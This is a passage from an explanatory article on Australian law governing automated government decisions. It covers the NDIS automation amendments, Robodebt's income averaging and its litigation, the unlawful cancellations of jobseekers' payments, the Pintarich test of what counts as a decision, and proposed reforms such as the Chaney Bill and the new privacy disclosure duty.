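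| Decisions needing judgement | Not mentioned | Expressly included, under published rules |
| Correcting the program | Not mentioned | The chief executive may substitute a different outcome |
| Telling the person affected | Not mentioned | Any notice that the law already requires must disclose that a program acted |

Section 59B(4) allows the chief executive to use programs for action that involves exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorised automated systems to make discretionary decisions.

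Under section 59D, before a program can take such action, the chief executive must make a "standard operating procedure instrument", a set of rules that specifies circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from them. The chief executive must be satisfied that a computer can detect those circumstances objectively and that the rules are consistent with how he or she might decide. Cases that do not fit the rules go to a human. The Parliament of Australia memorandum gives the example of a claim for a cheap item of assistive technology that is on an approved list and consistent with the person's plan. A program could approve this claim, but an official would have to consider a claim that failed any of those criteria.

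In another of the memorandum's examples, the NDIA may not pay a claim unless the chief executive is satisfied that the right person made it, in the right form and on time. Although "satisfied" refers to a state of mind, a computer can check all of those requirements. Section 8AAG of the tax law also uses the word, but its grounds for remission call for judgement. An official could write a rule for a few easy cases, such as very small amounts of interest, but not one that covered every case in which remission might be "otherwise appropriate".

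These sections therefore deal with the *Pintarich* majority's requirement of a mental process in two ways. Section 59B(5) treats the program's action "for all purposes" as the chief executive's, so nobody has to find a mental process in the individual case. The rules under section 59D also require the chief executive to first reach a conclusion about a whole class of cases, and the program then finds the cases that belong to it. Section 6A does not require anyone to reach such a conclusion.

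An official who reads a file may notice something that makes an apparently routine case unusual, but a program will take account of it only if the chief executive thought to include it in the rules in advance. Sending unlisted cases to a human does not solve this, because a difficult case may meet every listed criterion but differ in some other respect. The person affected could still argue that the chief executive had fettered the discretion, though the government could reply that Parliament expressly allowed fixed rules.

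### Safeguards and objections

The chief executive must publish a proposed instrument on the NDIA's website seven days before making it. The House added this requirement after concerns about transparency came up in a Senate inquiry. The chief executive must also announce which sections of the Act the agency has automated, and the annual report must describe the kinds of automated action that turned out to be wrong.

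Section 59E requires the chief executive to take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what he or she could validly do. These steps might include testing, audits and legal checks. But a program's decisions are not invalid just because the chief executive fails to take these steps or the NDIA forgets to tell someone that a program acted. The government reasoned that doubt about thousands of decisions a day could disrupt payments to people who depend on them.

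These clauses prevent someone from overturning a decision merely because the NDIA did not test its software, but they do not excuse a decision that breaches another part of the Act. A note to the section states that a decision may be invalid even if the chief executive took every reasonable step, and the memorandum confirms that judicial review remains available. People also keep any existing right to a review on the merits. In practice, however, someone who receives a wrong decision may not know enough about the program to say which part of the Act the decision breached.

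The advocacy organisation People with Disability Australia proposed an amendment to prohibit automated decision-making in its submission to the Senate inquiry, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Parliament did not enact such a ban. Brennan and colleagues accepted that automation could help the NDIS but wanted a general rule against automating discretion, with an exception where the result clearly benefits the person affected. They pointed out that every example in the original explanatory memorandum involved rejecting a claim. The revised memorandum includes the assistive technology example, in which a program approves a claim.

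Their strongest objection was to section 59C(2), which lets the Minister add almost any other section of the NDIS Act to the list. In theory, this could lead to the entire scheme being automated. Either house of Parliament can veto the Minister's choice, but where a section involves judgement, the Minister need only be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". The government said it had listed only sections where it was confident that automation would work, and wanted to be able to add others later. Age and residence requirements are under consideration. Brennan and colleagues replied that the government should not ask for the power to use a system until it could show that the system worked.

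They also criticised how mistakes are corrected. Only the chief executive can replace a program's outcome with a new one, and that power cannot be delegated. The government presented this as accountability at the highest level. But at 660,000 claims a day, one person can look at only a tiny fraction of the errors, and the chief executive does not have to consider requests. The submission also warned that people might lose internal review, because the Act bars officials from reviewing their own decisions and the law would treat all these decisions as the chief executive's. Section 59B(6) at least removes that bar for the chief executive.

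The decisions that matter most to participants are about how much support they receive. The government left the sections on its new planning system off the initial list, saying that it had more work to do and that computers would at least help officials with complex calculations. Brennan and colleagues doubted that an official's involvement would make much difference. By their account, an assessor would interview the person and enter the answers into a tool called I-CAN, but could not change the funding it generated, only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. They also feared that the Administrative Review Tribunal would lose its power to change a plan directly and could only send the person back for another assessment. In 2024–25 the NDIA's decision changed in 73% of the cases that people took to the Tribunal.

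## Robodebt and the proposals for a general law on automated decisions

Section 6A had been law for about 14 years when the government began using computers to raise welfare debts on a mass scale in 2015. Parliament had added the section for a narrower purpose. *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism* (Jobberns and Guihot, 2024) traces it to a debt recovery Bill. The government said at the time that a program would deduct instalments from the benefits of people who already owed it money. Under Robodebt, programs also worked out whether people owed anything.

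Section 6A is worded broadly enough to cover both tasks. But even with the power to use a program, the government needed proof of each debt, and it had none for hundreds of thousands of the debts it claimed.

### How averaging created false debts

Each year from 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services, which then paid benefits, sent the ATO a file of welfare recipients. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the ATO matched the names to its wage records and sent the results back. Those records gave annual income, but a person's benefit depends on income in each fortnight. The department's system divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit from the average.

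Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in a year. She worked for 13 fortnights at $2,000 a fortnight, then lost her job and spent the other 13 on benefits, correctly reporting that she had no earnings. Her average over the 26 fortnights was $1,000.

| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work, no benefits | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |

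The program would treat her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, calculate that she should have received less, and record the difference as a debt. The average also understates what she earned while working, but this does not cancel the error because she received no benefits in those months. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes. Carney (2026) points out in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the government already held data showing that it could not assume recipients' incomes were steady.

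Carney, a welfare law scholar at the University of Sydney, puts the number of unfounded debts at 794,000, raised against 526,000 people. He also criticises the government for reversing the burden of proof by making recipients disprove debts that the department had never established.

### The court cases and the compensation

The Commonwealth conceded the first decisive case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, before trial. On 27 November 2019 Justice Davies of the Federal Court made orders by consent in favour of Deanna Amato, a former benefit recipient. Carney, citing the orders, writes that a decision to raise a debt is legally "irrational" if it is not supported by evidence capable of proving the debt.

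In court submissions published by Victoria Legal Aid, lawyers made that argument for one recipient. They said the averaged figure established only "some chance" that she had been entitled to less. They also said the department had not evaluated the fortnightly income reports it held from her, and had not asked her employer for records, although it could have.

In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary held by APRA, Australia's prudential regulator. Headlines in iTnews' *Latest News* report that the government agreed to pay back $721 million in May and to pay $112 million in compensation in November to settle a class action. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021) and called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration".

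A further settlement in September 2025 cost the government $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. Carney puts the repayments and cancelled debts at $1.751 billion and the overall cost at $2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the first figure and the two settlements.

Neither case produced a contested ruling on what counts as a decision. The parties in *Amato* agreed on the orders. The class action settled, and a judge approving a settlement considers whether its terms are fair to the people it covers. No court had to decide whether a debt calculated by averaging income, often without an official's reasoning behind it, met the *Pintarich* majority's requirement of a mental process.

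### Could the *Pintarich* test have helped someone with a debt?

In *Pintarich* the ATO disowned a computer-generated letter because no officer had reached the conclusion in it, whereas in Robodebt the government enforced computer-generated debts that, in many cases, no officer had considered. A government that took both positions would be bound by its software only when that suited it, although the two disputes raised different legal questions, because Mr Pintarich had to show that a decision existed and Ms Amato had to show that one was unlawful.

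Commentators made the link between them. Huggins discussed both in 2018 as signs that administrative law was struggling with automation. Carney lists the meaning of "decision" among the problems that legal writers have raised in connection with Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, made 57 recommendations. None of them mentions *Pintarich* or proposes amending section 6A. The Commission did criticise the whole group of laws that includes section 6A. In a passage that IDM quotes, it called the amendments authorising automation "piecemeal" and objected that Parliament had set no standards for which decisions agencies should automate.

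Someone challenging a Robodebt debt could have tried the ATO's argument and said that nobody had decided she owed anything. If the law required a decision before the department could demand money, this might have stopped it from collecting. But an official could then have looked at the same averaged figure, concluded that she owed the money, and sent the demand again. The argument that succeeded was that an annual total cannot prove fortnightly earnings. It was stronger because it applied whether a person or a computer calculated the average.

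The argument could also have harmed her, because the department could have replied that without a decision there was nothing to review. *Baumgarten* makes that reply harder to defend in a tribunal, but the Full Court did not decide the case until 2026. Section 6A probably ruled out the argument for both sides, if the Secretary had properly arranged for the programs to make the decisions.

The *Pintarich* test would be riskier for someone whose debt a program had cancelled. Without a provision like section 6A, the department could revive the debt, just as the ATO pursued Mr Pintarich for the interest.

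Huggins notes that the presumption of regularity is also relevant to both disputes. When officials purport to use a power, courts presume that they have met the conditions for using it. This would favour the taxpayer in *Pintarich*, since the letter looked like an official act, but in a debt case it could favour the department, and the recipient would have to produce evidence to rebut it. People therefore need a practical way to show that a particular decision is wrong, as well as a rule that computer-generated documents count as decisions.

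### The benefit cancellations of 2022 to 2024

The unlawful cancellations of jobseekers' payments, the earlier example of outdated software, resemble *Pintarich* more closely because an officer took part in each case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how they happened.

Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. People who repeatedly fail to do so enter a "Penalty Zone". If they fail a third time there without a reasonable excuse, they can lose their benefit, and they must then wait four weeks and apply again.

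Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act provided that the Secretary "must" impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament changed the word to "may". An officer then had to consider whether the person had an excuse and, if not, whether cancellation was appropriate. The government's example was someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

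Nobody changed the computer system. Officers considered whether there was an excuse and recorded the failure if they found none, and the system then cancelled the payment automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officers never considered the second question and that the system had kept them from doing so. Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people lost their payments in this way. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* gives the same figure. Another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a related section after the department had decided to pause cancellations.

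The employment department explained that its policy staff thought its lawyers understood the automated process, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the amendment. The department had also believed that the new wording just reflected existing practice. It had draft advice about the legal risk by March 2024, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, but did not pause the cancellations until July.

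Much like Mr Celantano, each of these officers entered something into a system, which then produced a result the officer had not considered. On the *Pintarich* majority's test, it is hard to see who concluded that a payment should end. The Ombudsman did not have to solve that problem, and noted that section 6A treats a program's decisions as the Secretary's. The cancellations could therefore count as decisions, and they were unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion Parliament had created.

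The Royal Commission identified the removal of people from the process as a key factor in the harm Robodebt caused. The cancellations complicate that finding, because an officer handled each case and the result was still unlawful. Adding a person to an automated process helps only if that person considers everything the law requires.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance acknowledges that the courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretion. In this case, however, the system contained no rules for exercising the discretion and kept operating as if Parliament had not removed the word "must".

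DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025) records that the department accepted the recommendations. In December, the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), on how the agencies were correcting the cancellations.

The 2022 amendments had also required the department to make a "Digital Protections Framework" covering matters such as natural justice, transparency and privacy. More than three years later, it had not done so, and jobseekers still lacked that safeguard. The department told the Ombudsman that it was waiting for the government to finish its general policy on automated decision-making (ADM). The Ombudsman replied that the department could have made the framework and revised it later.

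### From the Royal Commission to the 2024 options

That general policy began with two recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In recommendation 17.1, the Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It also said that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review, and that departments should explain on their websites how they use automation and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit these systems.

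Publishing the rules might have exposed Robodebt early, since anyone who understood welfare payments could have seen the flaw in averaging. Neither recommendation would settle when a computer-generated letter binds an agency. A right of review helps people who want to overturn a result, whereas Mr Pintarich wanted the result in his letter to stand.

The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. In November 2024 it sought views on possible safeguards, set out in a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). The safeguards included risk assessments before an agency introduces a system, regular audits, and notice to people when a program has decided their case. The department also raised the idea of letting programs make only favourable decisions and sending all others to an official,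 though it thought this would add cost and delay where the law allows only one answer.

The department did not mention *Pintarich*, although one of its examples resembles the case. In the example, an officer enters data, a computer uses it to produce a pre-filled decision letter, and the officer reviews the letter and signs off on the decision. In *Pintarich*, Mr Celantano did not review the letter. The department did not say what should happen when an officer fails to do so.

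Its options for replacing a mistaken decision are more relevant. An official could be allowed to replace the program's decision whenever it was wrong, or only when the new decision would be better for the person affected. The department recognised a need for finality, but also a risk that people would receive windfalls from computer errors. It suggested protecting people who had relied on an incorrect decision and pointed to existing laws that do this. Some require the government to waive an overpayment if the person received the money in good faith and repaying it would cause severe financial hardship.

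A rule of that kind could have given Mr Pintarich an argument, since he borrowed money because of the letter. The argument might not have succeeded, because most of the loan went on tax he owed anyway. He would also first have had to show that there was a decision, since the protection would apply to an incorrect decision and the ATO's case was that it had made none about the interest. To settle the point, Parliament would have to protect reliance on official communications as well as on decisions, or define "decision" to include a conclusion that an agency has communicated but no official has reached.

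The department also considered covering "administrative action". Like the similar wording in the NDIS amendments, this would not necessarily make an agency honour the terms of a letter.

Consultation closed in January 2025. Carney has since argued that reforms after Robodebt have restored adequate ways for individuals to correct errors, but have done much less to prevent system-wide harm. He is concerned about programs that harm many people before anyone wins a case.

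### Government plans and the Chaney Bill

In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework to regulate automated decision-making in federal agencies. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes this work as one of five priorities for AI safety. The stated aim is fair, accurate and transparent decision-making, which does not commit the government to any particular rule about mistaken letters.

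Controversy over aged care had increased the pressure. In November 2025 the government made an assessment tool mandatory for working out how much support older people would receive. Human assessors collected the information but could not override the result, even when the tool gave less support to someone whose health had worsened. The department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a private member's Bill to make such tools support assessors' judgement instead of replacing it, but as of July the House of Representatives had not passed it.

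By September there had been some kind of fix, but Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House, complained that it covered only aged care and only "clearly incorrect" results. Her statement, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), announced her own Bill for the whole of government, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, which she introduced on 7 September. The Bill would require agencies to tell people when they had used automation, let officials override a computer's decision, and provide a right to a fast review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems.

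The register responds to a lack of disclosure. iTnews reported that the federal information regulator looked at the websites of 23 agencies authorised to use ADM and found that only four disclosed using it. People who do not know that a program was involved in a decision are unlikely to suspect a fault in the program.

The Bill is unlikely to become law, because private members' Bills rarely do without government support. *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), an item on Ms Chaney's website, reported that the government was unlikely to support the Bill because it was developing its own safeguards. The Attorney-General's spokesperson said that consultations were continuing.

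The safeguards Ms Chaney describes are mainly for people who have received a bad result. Even if Parliament passed the Bill, they would not determine when a letter binds an agency. A power to override could work against someone in Mr Pintarich's position if it let officials withdraw favourable results as well as correct harmful ones. A law that gives officials such a power needs to specify whether they can use it after someone has relied on the original result.

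### The privacy duty that starts on 10 December 2026

Parliament amended the Privacy Act in 2024 to require organisations covered by the Act, including federal agencies, to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. The Attorney-General's Department explained that the duty applies to substantially automated decisions that significantly affect a person's rights or interests. The policies must describe the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information used in them.

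The government has also agreed to give people a right to ask for meaningful information about how such decisions are made, but in the 2024 paper it left that proposal for later privacy reforms.

The new duty should make it easier to find out which agencies automate decisions. It does not require a notice in each case, so a taxpayer could read the ATO's privacy policy and still not know whether an officer had checked the letter she received. The duty also does not affect whether the ATO has to honour that letter.
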